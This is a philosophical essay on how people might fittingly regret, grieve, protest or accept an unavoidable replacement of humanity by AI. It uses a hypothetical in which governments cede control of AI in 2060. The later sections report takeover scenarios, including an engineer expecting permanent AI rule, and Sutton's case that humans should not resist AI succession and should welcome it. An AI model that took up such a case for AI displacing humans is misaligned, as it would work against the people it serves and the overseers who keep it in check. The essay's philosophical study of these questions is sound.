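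This seems a good answer, as long as the conservative applies the principle consistently. If an AI civilisation had flourished for centuries and someone proposed replacing it with slightly better humans, a conservative would have to object. Anyone who welcomed the humans would only be favouring their own species. For the same reason, once AI had replaced humanity, Cohen's principle would not support replacing the AIs with humans.

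Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge acts only by their consequences can also explain many of Cohen's examples, by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. On that approach, the 100 points for humans continuing should already include the significance of human history. If the successors still reach 130, there is no separate reason to prefer humans.

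Unavoidability affects one version of the conservative argument. Nebel suggested that preserving valuable things makes an outcome better because people then do what they have reason to do. If replacement is unavoidable and, as Streumer argues, there are no reasons to do the impossible, nobody fails to do what they have reason to do, and this explanation no longer works. But Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, prefers an "object-affecting" explanation, which focuses on the valuable thing itself. This explanation still applies when the loss is unavoidable, because an unstoppable fire destroys a painting just as completely as a vandal does.

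### What counts as humanity

In 2017, Johann Frick applied a similar idea to human survival. He argued that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. Sustaining humanity is different from creating as many happy lives as possible, but it still requires new generations, because the people who already exist can't be preserved forever. Someone who accepts Frick's view can reply to Lenman that humanity is worth sustaining even though it will eventually die out, just as a cathedral is worth maintaining even though it will eventually crumble.

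If Frick is right, the end of humanity would itself be a loss, even if it made no individual worse off. If that end were unavoidable, people may have no reason to try to sustain humanity, but humanity would still have value. They could respond to that value in other ways, such as by recording languages that would otherwise vanish.

The size of the loss depends on what "humanity" means. The paper *'Humanity'* considers the simple definition on which humanity goes extinct when the last *Homo sapiens* dies. It argues that philosophers seem to mean something slightly different, partly because many build their reasons for valuing humanity into the definition. If those reasons are our capacities for thought, art and morality, successors worth 130 would probably have them too, and humanity in that sense might continue. If the reasons include being this particular species, with its bodies and history,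 even excellent successors couldn't continue humanity. Shiller's small communities would keep the species alive, but a village of 10,000 people couldn't keep most human languages and ways of life going.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, treats this kind of continuity as a matter of degree. He evaluates an outcome for a community by multiplying each being's wellbeing, w, by its connectedness to the community, c, and adding up the results:

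S = Σ c(i) · w(i)

A being's connectedness is the share it carries of the community's pattern, which includes memories, relationships and values. Beings that carry the same information split the credit for it, so a million identical copies together count for no more than one.

Hendrycks argues that this protects humanity from replacement. He proves that adding a vast number of barely happy strangers to a flourishing society would lower S, because the newcomers take a share of the credit for generic information, such as a common language, from people who are better off. But the change in S is proportional to the newcomers' wellbeing minus that of the existing members. If the successors are happier than humans, adding them raises S, so the proof does not protect humanity from successors worth 130.

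The basic formula gives a better argument. Suppose humans carry the whole pattern and each has a wellbeing of 10, so S is 1 × 10 = 10. Successors with a wellbeing of 13 then replace them but carry only 20% of the pattern. S falls to 0.2 × 13 = 2.6, however many successors there are. For S to stay at 10, they would have to carry 10/13 of the pattern, or about 77%.

This measures the existing community's loss, not whether the world gets worse, because the formula gives weight only to what resembles that community. Successors who applied the formula using their own pattern could get the opposite answer. The calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone can prevent replacement. But if replacement is unavoidable, people could still reduce the loss by passing on more of their pattern.

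Hendrycks also suggests giving extra protection to anyone who is irreplaceable. A spouse's death destroys a shared history that nobody can restore, whereas deleting an AI assistant with a backup doesn't. In one version, he uses the logarithm of an irreplaceable person's wellbeing, w, which falls towards minus infinity as w approaches zero, so no gain to others could justify destroying that person. However, his complete formula, which also covers suffering, uses ln(w + 1), which is 0 when w is 0, so the penalty is no longer infinite. Irreplaceability can therefore be a reason to preserve someone, but this formula doesn't make it an absolute one.

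### Projects that need later people

Samuel Scheffler imagined a world in which everyone becomes infertile, and thought that much of what we do now depends on there being people after us. A scientist may work on a cure for cancer that she doesn't expect to see, but she would probably lose heart if she learned there would be no patients. On this view, replacement harms people alive before it happens, because some of their projects lose their point.

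Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that sufficiently human-like artificial beings could provide what Scheffler called the "collective afterlife", the continuation of other people's lives after our own deaths. This is plausible for some projects, since a composer or a mathematician could reasonably hope for an appreciative audience of AIs. It is less plausible for the cancer researcher, or for parents who teach their children Welsh so that Welsh families will go on speaking it.

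Cholbi argues that hoping that people will exist after us doesn't require the outlook on value that Scheffler describes, and he thinks this criticism bears on Lenman's view too. If he is right, the end of humanity could disappoint people with very different ideas about what makes life worthwhile.

Replacement would undermine these projects whether or not anyone could prevent it, since the cancer researcher would have no patients in either case. How much people lose also depends on how much warning they get. If they learn in 2061 that AI will replace humanity in 2090, a young scientist can choose work that will help people before then. An older colleague who has already spent forty years on a treatment that won't be ready until 2095 has lost much more.

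## Regret and grief for what could not be prevented

The older scientist has lost forty years of work, and nobody can give them back. She can still have something to be upset about, even if a friend is right that being upset would do no good.

### Choosing and feeling

Brennan and Southwood hold that people ought to do only what is feasible, but they think feasibility limits feelings much less than it limits actions. Doing one thing means giving up the chance to do another, they argue, so we judge a choice by comparing it with the alternatives the person really had. Attitudes don't compete in this way. Someone can love both Schubert's String Quintet and Debussy's quartet, and needn't compare them to find the Schubert noble. An attitude can therefore suit its object regardless of what anyone could have done instead.

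Brennan and Southwood also deny that attitudes matter only because of the actions they lead to. In a famous case from Bernard Williams, Jim must either shoot one of twenty captives or let soldiers shoot all twenty. Brennan and Southwood think Jim would be a moral monster if he felt no guilt or anything like it, even if he chose correctly.

The musical example doesn't fully support their conclusion, because regret, unlike admiration, always involves a comparison. Williams described the central thought of regret as something like "how much better if it had been otherwise". But the better alternative needn't be one that anyone could have chosen. A couple who regret the rain on their wedding day are comparing it with sunshine they had no power to arrange. So Brennan and Southwood seem right about regret, though for a different reason from the one they give.

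Brennan and Southwood accept that a person ought to have an attitude only if it is feasible for that person to have it. A toddler who doesn't understand what a species is therefore can't have an obligation to regret the end of humanity. But an event can still merit an attitude that a person is unable to have. The death of a baby's mother merits grief even though the baby can't yet understand what has happened.

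They return to the man who couldn't stop children from cutting their feet on broken glass because the children had tied him to a tree. They conclude that nothing rules out his feeling deep regret or even guilt, but they leave open whether other people should think the guilt misplaced. So we still have to ask which attitudes an unavoidable replacement of humans by AI would merit.

### Why useless grief can still be fitting

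Grief can be fitting even if it does no good. Timmerman points out in The Philosophers' Magazine that lamenting a robbery might be imprudent, since it would only make you unhappy, but that losing everything you own still merits lament. Grief is unfitting if it gets its object wrong, as fear does when the snake turns out to be a garden hose. People who call grief misplaced because it would change nothing confuse whether it is fitting with whether it does any good.

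Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in 2000 that people commit the "moralistic fallacy" when they infer that an emotion doesn't fit its object from the fact that it would be wrong to feel it. A review of their later book *Rational Sentimentalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses the example of a racist joke. There may be moral reasons not to be amused by it, but they don't show that it isn't funny. Inferring that grief doesn't fit its object from the fact that it isn't useful is a closely related mistake.

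Requiring feelings to change something would also rule out appropriate ones. A widower's grief won't bring his wife back, so by that standard nobody should ever grieve for the dead. Nor should grandparents be delighted when a grandchild is born safely, since their delight doesn't make the birth any safer.

Usefulness does matter when people decide how to manage their feelings. Brennan and Southwood borrow an example from John Broome, in which a sick man always recovers one day later than he expects to. He will recover soonest if he believes that he will be well tomorrow, so he benefits from believing this even though it is false. Similarly, people in 2061 might look after one another better if they stayed cheerful, and that could be a good reason to try, but it wouldn't make the end of humanity a cheerful event.

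### Bystanders, researchers and later generations

Williams's best-known example of regret is a lorry driver who, while driving carefully, kills a child who runs out in front of him. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, explains that Williams expected the driver to feel something like self-reproach, even though the driver caused the death without being morally responsible for it. Williams called this agent-regret. A bystander might be just as horrified but wouldn't think "I did this".

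Scarre (2017), in *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret*, distinguishes several such feelings by the thoughts that typically go with them. The last column of the table shows how his distinctions apply to the case in which a few governments knowingly give up control of AI in 2060 and so make replacement unavoidable.

| Feeling | Typical thought | Whom it could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Regret that something is so | It would have been much better otherwise | Anyone who cares about what humanity will lose |
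| Agent-regret | It would have been much better otherwise, and I helped to cause it | A careful researcher whose work contributed |
| Remorse | I wish I hadn't done that wrong thing | Ministers who gave up control |
| Guilt | I admit that I did wrong, and I wish I hadn't | The same ministers |

Remorse and guilt are closely related, but Scarre holds that guilt also involves acknowledging that one has done wrong. He agrees with most writers that guilt doesn't fit the lorry driver, who did nothing wrong.

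The first kind of regret may be broad. Richardson (2025) argues in *An encompassing account of regret* that people can regret things that lie in the future and things that nobody did. A bereaved man can regret that he won't get another birthday call from his father. Other philosophers have suggested that people can regret human mortality, or the extinction of the dinosaurs. On her account, a person who feels regret regards one state of affairs as settled and another as possible but not actual. The settled one is worse for something the person values, and they feel discomfort at this.

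Suppose a Welsh teacher learns in 2061 that AI will replace humanity in 2090. She can fittingly regret, for the sake of the Welsh language, that humans will not continue, even though everyone she knows is still alive.

On the same account, regret doesn't fit if it represents something as settled when it isn't, or something as possible when it's impossible. Someone who regrets replacement today as though it were already settled may be making the first mistake, and fear would probably fit better.

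Richardson allows regret about alternatives that could never easily have happened. Scarre thinks such regret becomes fantastical, citing Draper's example of failing to find Aladdin's lamp. But he agrees that we can regret something even if we can't see how anyone could have brought about a better alternative. He says we feel dismay rather than regret only when we can't imagine a better alternative without wild speculation. Until 2060, humanity had a realistic prospect of continuing, so on either view people can regret losing it. If AI was always bound to replace any species clever enough to invent it, Scarre might call our feelings dismay, but that would give us little reason to feel better.

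Scarre and Richardson also disagree about who can regret what. Scarre finds it strained to say that we regret Caesar's assassination or the Black Death, because we weren't involved as agents, victims or close witnesses. Richardson's test is whether the event affected something the person values. Jacobson had objected that if people can regret mere states of affairs, a present-day historian has as much standing as Neville Chamberlain to regret the policy of appeasing Hitler. Richardson replies that many people can regret the policy because the war harmed something they value, but only Chamberlain could regret his own part in it. Everyone alive in 2090 would meet both tests. A woman who expects to die of old age in 2085 is a harder case for Scarre, but she may have grandchildren, or have spent her life on work that depends on later people.

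Agent-regret is more complicated when replacement is unavoidable. The lorry driver can think that the child would be alive if he had taken another road, but an engineer whose colleagues would have finished her work can't think that her refusal would have saved anyone. Her regret could still make sense if, as Wojtowicz argues in *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, people can feel agent-regret without regretting the result. A manager may be glad that a dangerous factory has closed but wish that someone else had dismissed the workers. Similarly, the engineer can regret having helped to replace humanity even if she thinks the successors will be better than we are.

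Whether a researcher should accept such regret may depend on what she knew. In *When should we regret?*, McQueen (2017) argues that people should reject regret about a decision that made sense at the time, given their values and the reasons available to them. For example, Sam loves trying new food, orders an exotic dish and gets sick. McQueen thinks she shouldn't reproach herself for her choice or let it pain her. But David should accept his regret, because he orders a strong cocktail on a first date knowing that alcohol makes him behave badly. On this view, a researcher should reject regret about publishing a method she had good reason to think safe, but accept it if she ignored her own test results.

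McQueen discusses regret that includes self-reproach, so he and Williams are partly talking about different feelings. But his standard seems too lenient, because it measures a decision only against the values the person held at the time. Briley (2019), in *The Normative Justifications of Regret*, objects with the example of Fred, who as a teenager was encouraged by his community's code of honour to fight people whose expressions seemed disrespectful, and did so. Twenty years later he regrets it, but McQueen's view implies that he has no grounds to. A researcher who in 2055 cared about beating her rivals and hardly at all about human survival would have the same excuse. If she later came to care, it would be strange to tell her that she had nothing to regret.

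Someone born in 2070 had no part in the 2060 decision, so agent-regret, remorse and guilt about it wouldn't fit her. They wouldn't fit most bystanders either, although someone who had a real chance to object and kept quiet might feel guilty about that. All of them can still regret that humanity will end.

### Bittner's case against regret

Rüdiger Bittner argued in 1992 that it is unreasonable to regret things one did. He drew on Spinoza, who wrote in Part IV, Proposition 54 of his *Ethics* that a person who repents is "twice wretched". Acting badly is one misery, and suffering over it is another.

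People usually defend the pain of regret by saying that it makes us behave better in future. According to Briley, Bittner replied that this defence confuses a reasonable person who feels no regret with a heartless one. A reasonable person can understand that he acted badly and learn from it without being in pain. Spinoza himself was more tolerant of repentance, because he thought that people rarely live by reason and that repentance does more good than harm for those who don't.

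Bittner's point about usefulness is especially strong for an unavoidable replacement, because there will be no later chance to take better care of humanity. A defense of regret in this case should not rely on regret's effects on future conduct.

Bittner thought that a person could say of a past act that he did it but is "no longer in it". Scarre replies by asking how you would feel if someone who had done you a great injury told you this. You would probably think that he hadn't fully grasped what he did to you. If governments gave up control of AI in 2060 and told their citizens five years later that they had moved on, they would deserve a similar reaction.

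That reply works only for people who did something wrong. Richardson's account suggests a more general one. On her view, valuing something involves being emotionally vulnerable to how it fares. People who value things and can imagine how they might have gone better will inevitably feel some regret. They could get rid of a particular regret only by changing what they value or what they take to be settled or possible. Someone who learned that humanity was ending and felt nothing would escape Spinoza's second misery, but we might doubt that humanity had ever mattered to them.

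Bittner could answer that calm concern is also a way to value something. A calm nurse may care more about a patient than a tearful visitor. That is a good reason not to measure how much people care by how much they suffer, but it doesn't show that the visitor's tears are unreasonable.

### What grief is about

People can regret a small mistake, such as buying the wrong train ticket, but they don't grieve over it. Cholbi, in *Grieving Our Way Back to Meaningfulness*, argues that we grieve for people in whom we have invested our "practical identities", Christine Korsgaard's term for the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being a member of a profession or someone's friend. Most of these identities depend on other people, so a death can leave a survivor unsure how to go on. His account explains why people grieve for a mentor or a political leader whom they admired but never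 loved. News that a storm has killed hundreds of strangers may distress people, but on Cholbi's view that distress isn't grief.

According to Cholbi, people grieve for the loss of the relationship as it was. Their grief can't simply be for what the dead person lost, because people grieve even when death spared someone a painful decline. It also can't simply be for the harm to the mourner, because people sometimes grieve for abusive spouses. The relationship often continues in an altered form, as when a widow holds imaginary conversations with her husband.

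Cholbi also rejects Seneca's advice that someone who has lost a friend should find another, as he would replace a lost cloak. Something is still missing even if the new friend is just as good. If Cholbi is right, the quality of humanity's successors can't by itself make grief for humans unfitting.

Ratcliffe, Richardson and Millar (2023), in *On the Appropriateness of Grief to its Object*, worry that Cholbi leaves too little room for concern about the person who died. A mother who would give her own life to have her daughter back isn't thinking only about their relationship. Ratcliffe and his colleagues propose that grief is about a loss of "life possibilities" around which people have organised their projects, habits and expectations.

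This explains why people who wanted children and couldn't have them may grieve even though nobody has died. For example, Kate Gross, who knew she didn't have long to live, often thought about Josie, the third child she had planned to have, and imagined her growing older in a parallel world.

### Why grief fades

Most people grieve less as time passes, which Marušić, in *Do Reasons Expire?*, finds puzzling. He grieved when his mother died, and later his grief almost disappeared. Four claims about this all seem true, but they are hard to reconcile:

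1. Grief is a response to a reason.
2. His reason for grief was his mother's death.
3. Her death doesn't change over time.
4. It isn't wrong for him to grieve less over time.

If the reason to grieve is still there, he seems to be failing to respond to it. He can't solve the puzzle by saying that endless grief would ruin his life, because that shows only that it is useful for grief to fade. Marušić considers four solutions and argues that none works.

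Ratcliffe and colleagues think grief is partly the process of taking in a loss. On their view, the puzzle arises from treating grief as a reaction to a fact the mourner has already taken in. After her husband died, the writer Joan Didion couldn't give away the rest of his shoes, and realised this was because he would need them if he came back. She knew he was dead, but her life was still arranged around him. As mourners rearrange their lives, such conflicts usually become rarer and weaker. Someone whose grief never changed would have failed to adjust to what had happened.

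This explains why a mourner's own sense of disruption fades, but it doesn't so easily explain why sorrow on the dead person's behalf should fade, since Marušić's mother has still lost years of life however well he rebuilds his own.

The puzzle matters here because people would probably get used to an unavoidable replacement. Suppose most people are distraught when they learn of it in 2061, but nearly all have returned to ordinary life by 2065. Their recovery wouldn't show that they had little to grieve for, just as a bereaved father's starting to enjoy football again doesn't show that his daughter's death has become less bad.

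### Grieving for a species, and in advance

Cholbi writes about the deaths of particular people, and his account may not allow grief for humanity, since almost all humans are strangers to each other. But "human being" comes first in the list of practical identities he quotes from Korsgaard, and he allows grief for people we know only through admiration or hope, such as artists and miscarried children. Someone could go further than Cholbi and say that a historian who understands her life as part of human history has invested her identity in humanity as a whole.

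Research on environmental change suggests that people grieve for more than individuals. In 2018, Ashlee Cunsolo and Neville Ellis described "ecological grief", grief for species, ecosystems and landscapes that people have lost or expect to lose. They drew on their work with Inuit communities in northern Canada and farmers in Western Australia. Ratcliffe and colleagues could easily explain these cases, because people who live off the land build their plans and habits around it. Someone who reads about the decline of a frog species she has never seen may be sincerely sad, but it is less clear that she is grieving.

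Grief for a future loss need not be premature if grief is about lost possibilities, because possibilities can disappear before people do. Suppose governments give up control of AI in 2060, making the replacement of humans in 2090 unavoidable. Everyone then loses the prospect of descendants in the next century thirty years before replacement happens, so people who grieve in 2061 are responding to a loss that has already occurred. The same grief in 2055 would treat replacement as settled while people could still prevent it, and could be a serious mistake if it led them to stop trying.

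This account also helps explain why someone born in 2070, who has always known that humans will be replaced in 2090, might grieve less than her grandparents even though the same thing is happening to all of them. They built their lives around a future that then vanished, and she never did. She can still regret replacement as much as they do, since regret requires only a better possibility and something she values. Similarly, a child who grows up beside a dried-up lake may not miss swimming in it, but she can learn from old photographs what the village lost.

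## Protest against what cannot be stopped

A drought or a mining company can dry up a village's lake. The villagers have the same loss to grieve either way, but if the company drained the lake, they can also march to its offices and protest. The march may look absurd if the water will never come back, and objecting to an unavoidable replacement of humans by AI may look absurd for the same reason.

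### Why hopeless protest can look confused

The case against such protest is short:

1. To protest against something is to demand that somebody stop it.
2. A demand makes sense only if its addressee can meet it.
3. Nobody can stop an unavoidable replacement.
4. So it makes no sense to protest against one.

The premise about demands is closely related to "ought implies can". In its weaker form, an impossible demand is only pointless, like telling Ray to call the police when he can't leave his chair. In its stronger form, the demand is confused. Kühler (2015), in *Demanding the Impossible*, rejects the stronger form but sets out what he considers its most plausible version, using P. F. Strawson's sentence "The king of France is wise". France has no king, so on Strawson's view the sentence is neither true nor false, although we understand it. In the same way, "the governments ought to stop replacement"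 would be neither true nor false if they can't stop it. We would understand a banner with those words on it, but it wouldn't express a valid demand.

The Underground Man, the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864), is the extreme case of such protest. He is a retired civil servant in St Petersburg who resents the laws of nature and the fact that two times two makes four. He compares them to a stone wall that he admits he can't break through, but he doesn't accept his lack of strength as a reason to be reconciled to it. He also describes the humiliation of toothache, in which the sufferer has no enemy to blame for his pain.

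If the Underground Man wants someone to change arithmetic, he is confused. Nobody decided that two times two should make four, and nobody can describe a world in which it makes five. But anyone can describe a future in which humans continue, and AI systems that replaced us would exist because people had built them.

Dostoevsky's Underground Man has a better complaint against people than against arithmetic, because people can answer him. He imagines them telling him that protest is useless because nature doesn't ask his permission, and he objects to their using science to tell him how to live. Someone who hears that AI is as certain as two times two makes four can likewise object to whoever says so, especially if the speaker is building it.

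### Values that nobody can realise

Kühler (2013), in *Who Am I to Uphold Unrealizable Normative Claims?*, denies that a demand makes sense only if its addressee can meet it. He discusses people who hold themselves to standards they can't always meet, such as a parent who means to help her children whenever they need it, or a tutor who means to give every student detailed feedback on every paper, although some weeks there are too many papers. If "ought" presupposes "can", these people seem to be making a silly mistake. So does Sophie, if she still holds that she must protect both her children when a Nazi officer makes her choose between them. Kühler thinks it would be harsh and misguided to call her silly.

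One could reply that these standards are only ideals, which describe what would be best without requiring it of anyone. Kühler answers that such ideals can't explain why the tutor has to do his best. They would make doing his best admirable but optional, which isn't how a devoted tutor sees it. Defenders of "ought implies can" could say that the tutor has a duty to do his best, which by definition he can fulfil. Kühler then asks what the tutor is supposed to do his best at, and we can't answer without mentioning the standard he can't meet. That is a fair point about how we measure the tutor's best, but we can measure a runner against a time that no human could achieve without saying that she has a duty to achieve it.

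Kühler's more general argument is about direction of fit. If a map shows a bridge that doesn't exist, the map is wrong and should be corrected, but if an architect's plan shows a bridge that hasn't been built, the plan isn't wrong and the world has to change to match it. Kühler thinks normative claims are like the plan, so when the world can't match them, they are unfulfilled but not false.

This argument shows that a standard can survive even if nobody can meet it, but not that it makes sense to protest to the people building AI. Kühler partly agrees. He thinks upholding an impossible claim is often stupid in practice, and demanding the impossible from people is normally unfair. He makes an exception for people who make themselves unable to do what is demanded. If you promise to drive a friend to the airport and then wreck your car to get out of it, your friend can still fairly hold you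 to the promise.

The governments that give up control of AI in 2060 are in the same position. On Kühler's view, citizens in 2061 could still fairly insist that those governments ought to keep humanity safe. It would be unfair to demand the same of someone born in 2070. Vranas, by contrast, would blame the governments only for giving up control.

### What protesters can still ask for

It is easier to reject the premise that protesters always demand that somebody stop something. People who march on the anniversary of a massacre, for example, are protesting killings that nobody can now stop.

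In *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, Hieronymi (2001) offers an explanation of what such people are doing, arguing that resentment is itself a form of protest. Suppose a colleague humiliates you and nobody ever acknowledges that it was wrong. According to Hieronymi, his act still makes the claim that it is acceptable to treat you like this, and your resentment challenges that claim. It rests on three judgements: that the act was wrong, that people can expect better of your colleague, and that you ought not to be wronged.

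Such a protest can succeed without changing what happened. If your colleague sincerely apologises, he withdraws the claim, and your resentment loses its point. Hieronymi compares this to the way a spouse's leaving changes what the marriage vows mean to you, but not what your spouse intended on the wedding day. She adds that you can protest against what someone did without wanting them to suffer for it; you may only want an apology.

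The ministers who gave up control in 2060 to stay ahead of their rivals treated their citizens' hopes for later generations as something they could trade away. In 2061 those citizens can demand that the ministers admit this was wrong. The ministers are able to admit it, so even someone who thinks a demand makes sense only if it can be met can accept this one.

Hieronymi concedes that her account is still very metaphorical, and a sceptic might ask why anyone should feel threatened by a claim that nobody has put into words. She answers that we ought to care what other people think, because disregarding someone's judgement is a way of disregarding that person. This answer works well for ministers who are still in office. It explains less clearly why a claim should remain threatening once everyone who made it is dead, although a government that outlives its ministers can still apologise for what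 they did.

### Protest and self-respect

Protest may also matter because of its effect on the protester. *Self-Respect and Protest* (Boxill 1976) discusses a dispute from around 1900 between the Black American leaders Booker T. Washington and W. E. B. Du Bois. Washington accepted that protest could sometimes improve conditions. But he thought people who couldn't take decisive steps to end a wrong should stay silent and wait for an opportunity, because to keep "advertising" the wrong was to beg for sympathy. Du Bois denied that protest was an appeal for sympathy. He thought people who never openly expressed their outrage would eventually lose their self-respect, however hard they worked against injustice in other ways.

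Boxill sides with Du Bois. He argues that people have reason to protest both to show that they respect themselves and to know that they do. Crooked Timber's *Self-respect, justice and black resistance* (2020) similarly argues that oppression can make people doubt that they are anyone's equal, and that by demanding justice they affirm that they are, even when the evidence suggests they won't get it.

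Vasanthakumar (2026), in *Repairing Self-Respect*, raises the objection that equanimity might be a better sign of self-respect than protest, since self-respect has to survive some adversity and a person whose sense of worth collapses at the first insult doesn't have much of it. But a person can protest with equanimity, for example by calmly refusing to shake a minister's hand. Boxill's point about knowledge also helps answer the objection. Serene silence and frightened silence look the same from outside, and a woman who has kept quiet for years may not be sure which hers is. Speaking up would give her some evidence about which it was.

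Self-respect gives people a reason to protest only when somebody has treated them as if they counted for less. Citizens would have this reason if their government gave away their future without asking them. If people freely chose a peaceful replacement, the last generation might be very sad about it, but they would not have this reason to protest because nobody would have treated them that way.

### Anger that does no good

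In 1965 James Baldwin and William F. Buckley debated at the Cambridge Union whether the American dream had come at the expense of Black Americans. Baldwin spoke with anger about the unpaid labour that had built the country. Buckley granted that the situation was "dastardly" but asked what anyone should do about it, and warned that Black anger would end in violence from whites. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, uses the debate to examine the idea that people shouldn't be angry if their anger makes things worse. She grants for the sake of argument that anger usually does make things worse, but argues that it can still be apt, just as grief can be fitting when it is useless.

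Anger is harder to justify than regret, though. A couple can regret the rain on their wedding day, but they can't be aptly angry about it. Srinivasan holds that apt anger requires a genuine moral violation, whereas disappointment requires only that things didn't go as one wished. The angry person must also know about the violation, and be angry because of it and in proportion to it. Lifelong fury over a white lie about one's cooking would be out of proportion.

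To show what apt anger is worth, Srinivasan imagines a person who has all the correct moral beliefs and does everything she should, but feels nothing about the injustices she knows of. Something seems to be missing in her, as it would be in someone who knew a painting was beautiful but couldn't appreciate it. Anger is also a way of publicly marking a wrong and calling on others to recognise it.

Srinivasan doesn't conclude that people should always give in to apt anger. Sometimes they can do more good by letting it go, but she thinks they sacrifice something when they do. She considers it a further injustice that victims of injustice have to choose between anger they are entitled to and a better life. A critic like Buckley has to explain why whether anger is useful should always matter more than whether it is apt.

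One of her examples is especially relevant to arguments from inevitability. An unfaithful lover tells his partner not to be angry because it will only make him cheat more. This gives his partner another reason to be angry, since he talks about his own conduct as if he had no control over it. An AI developer who says that anger is pointless because someone will build the technology anyway is doing something similar. The parallel isn't perfect, because the lover could stop cheating, whereas one developer can't stop the others. But the developer can stop contributing, and people can be angry about the contribution.

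Someone born in 2070 could fittingly feel anger about the ministers' decision in 2060, though not remorse for it. Srinivasan considers whether people can be aptly angry only about things they have some personal connection to, and warns that this idea can turn into moral parochialism. The woman born in 2070 would meet even that requirement, since the ministers took away a future that could have been hers or her children's.

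### An addressee for the protest

Flanigan (2023), in *Futile Resistance as Protest*, starts from a puzzle about self-defence. Philosophers usually say that a victim may harm an attacker only if doing so is necessary to avert the attack and can succeed. A woman who scratches a rapist's face with no hope of stopping him fails that test, yet surely she does nothing wrong. Some philosophers reply that she is successfully defending her honour or dignity. Flanigan argues that the woman is expressing her rejection of what he is doing to her, which makes her act a protest rather than a defence of anything.

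Flanigan illustrates this with Frederick Douglass, who as a slave told the "slave breaker" Edward Covey that he would resist "come what might". Covey never beat him again, but Douglass couldn't have known that when he fought back. In Flanigan's view, the resistance would have been justified even if it had failed, because it was a fitting response to how Covey had treated him.

Flanigan thinks a fitting protest must be proportionate to the wrong, adequately express rejection of it, and address the person or group responsible. He says shouting into the void may be cathartic or poetic, but it isn't fitting protest. Hieronymi similarly thinks that resenting a natural injury credits nature with a moral sense it doesn't have. A comet about to wipe out humanity would merit terror and grief, but there would be nobody to protest to, unless some government had neglected to build a defence.

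People design AI, pay for it, train it and decide when to release it. Even if replacement were the next step in the development of the universe, it would happen through their decisions, unlike a comet strike, so protesters would still have someone to address after no one could change the outcome. The makers might answer that they couldn't have done otherwise, but that excuse is weak if it only means that others would have built the systems in their place.

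Protesters still have to accuse the right people of the right thing. They can't fairly tell one engineer that she ended humanity if her colleagues would have finished the work without her, but they can tell her that she took part. If two companies each kept going because the other did, protesters can ask both why they never tried to reach an agreement. Flanigan also argues that it is appropriate for people protesting against the police to target their fellow citizens only if those citizens share some responsibility. By that standard, people who block a road to protest against AI need to explain how the drivers are partly responsible.

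Flanigan defends even violent protest in some cases, but his main examples are people under direct attack or in slavery, for whom words may be an inadequate response. His defense doesn't imply that anyone may attack ministers or engineers, because people can fully reject a government's policy or a company's product through speeches, strikes and votes, so violence would be gratuitous.

People could also protest to the AI systems if the systems understood what they were doing to humans and could answer for it. If not, protesting to them would be like protesting to a flood, and only the people who built or released them could answer. Hieronymi thinks an event can make a claim only if whoever caused it can make moral statements through actions, which is why we rarely resent what small children do.

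### Protest with and without hope

Most people who object publicly to the way companies are developing AI would probably deny that the outcome is inevitable. For example, the AI workers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked the US government for tools to slow AI development down, and people usually ask for such tools because they think the tools could make a difference.

An engineer who resigns because she won't help build a system she thinks dangerous may not have given up hope either. She is refusing to take part, which can make sense whether or not the outcome can still be changed.

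If she resigned in 2061, correctly believing that replacement was already unavoidable, her resignation would be a real case of hopeless protest. Her resignation letter couldn't save humanity, but she could still use it to tell her employer that the company had done wrong and ought to admit it.

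## Acceptance, reconciliation and welcoming the successor

The engineer who resigned in 2061 believed that replacement was coming and still objected to it. Other people who believe it is coming accept it, and a few are delighted. Both groups tend to give inevitability as a reason, but inevitability is a much better reason for acceptance than for delight.

### Four stances

Suppose a doctor correctly tells a woman that her cancer will kill her within a year, whatever anyone does. She can believe him. She can stop struggling and give up chemotherapy. She can be reconciled to dying and think about it without bitterness. Or she can welcome death, perhaps because she is in terrible pain or expects to see her husband in heaven. She can do some of these without the others. Some patients believe the doctor but continue treatment for a few extra months, and others stop treatment but stay furious until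 the end.

People can take the same four stances towards replacement.

| Stance | What it is | What it needs besides inevitability |
|---|---|---|
| Believing it will happen | A prediction | Nothing |
| Ceasing to struggle | A decision | Struggling has no other worthwhile aim, such as delay |
| Being reconciled to it | A settled attitude | Something in the situation that a person can affirm |
| Welcoming it | Gladness | The outcome is good, or better than the alternative |

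Knowing that an outcome is inevitable is a strong reason to stop trying to prevent it. But people also struggle to delay an outcome or make it gentler. For example, a patient who gives up on a cure usually still wants painkillers.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a man who builds AI at one of the large laboratories. He thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and that it would end with a (hopefully kind) AI ruling over everyone permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, though he thought it much better than everyone dying. He expects AI succession and seems to have stopped struggling against it, but he doesn't welcome it. He is also helping to build the AI, which goes further than giving up the struggle.

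Sutton has recommended both not resisting succession by AI and being glad about it. He has said that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist", according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. If resistance could not change anything, his advice not to resist would only save people effort. The advice matters more if resistance could do harm or succeed, but then Sutton needs a reason to think the result would be worse than succession.

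### Sutton's case for welcoming

Sutton gave Patel several such reasons, separately from his four-step argument that succession is inevitable. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand themselves and to think better, and finding out what intelligence is would be a great success for science and the humanities.

Understanding intelligence would be an achievement, but creating a successor is a different one. People can admire the physics behind the atom bomb without being glad that the bomb was built. Humans would also have more chance to enjoy what they had learned about intelligence if they were not replaced.

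Sutton's second reason takes the point of view of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. Sutton calls these the four great stages of the universe. Plants, animals and humans are "replicators", which can make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents can have an intelligent child while knowing nothing about intelligence. Designers who understood intelligence could change it in new ways and at new speeds, and their AIs could design others. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this.

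The replacement of humans by AI may well be a major transition and still be a change for the worse. The asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs also began a new stage in the history of life. Patel also worried that AIs we don't fully understand might gain great power very quickly. If he is right that we don't fully understand them, these AIs don't yet fit Sutton's description of designed intelligence.

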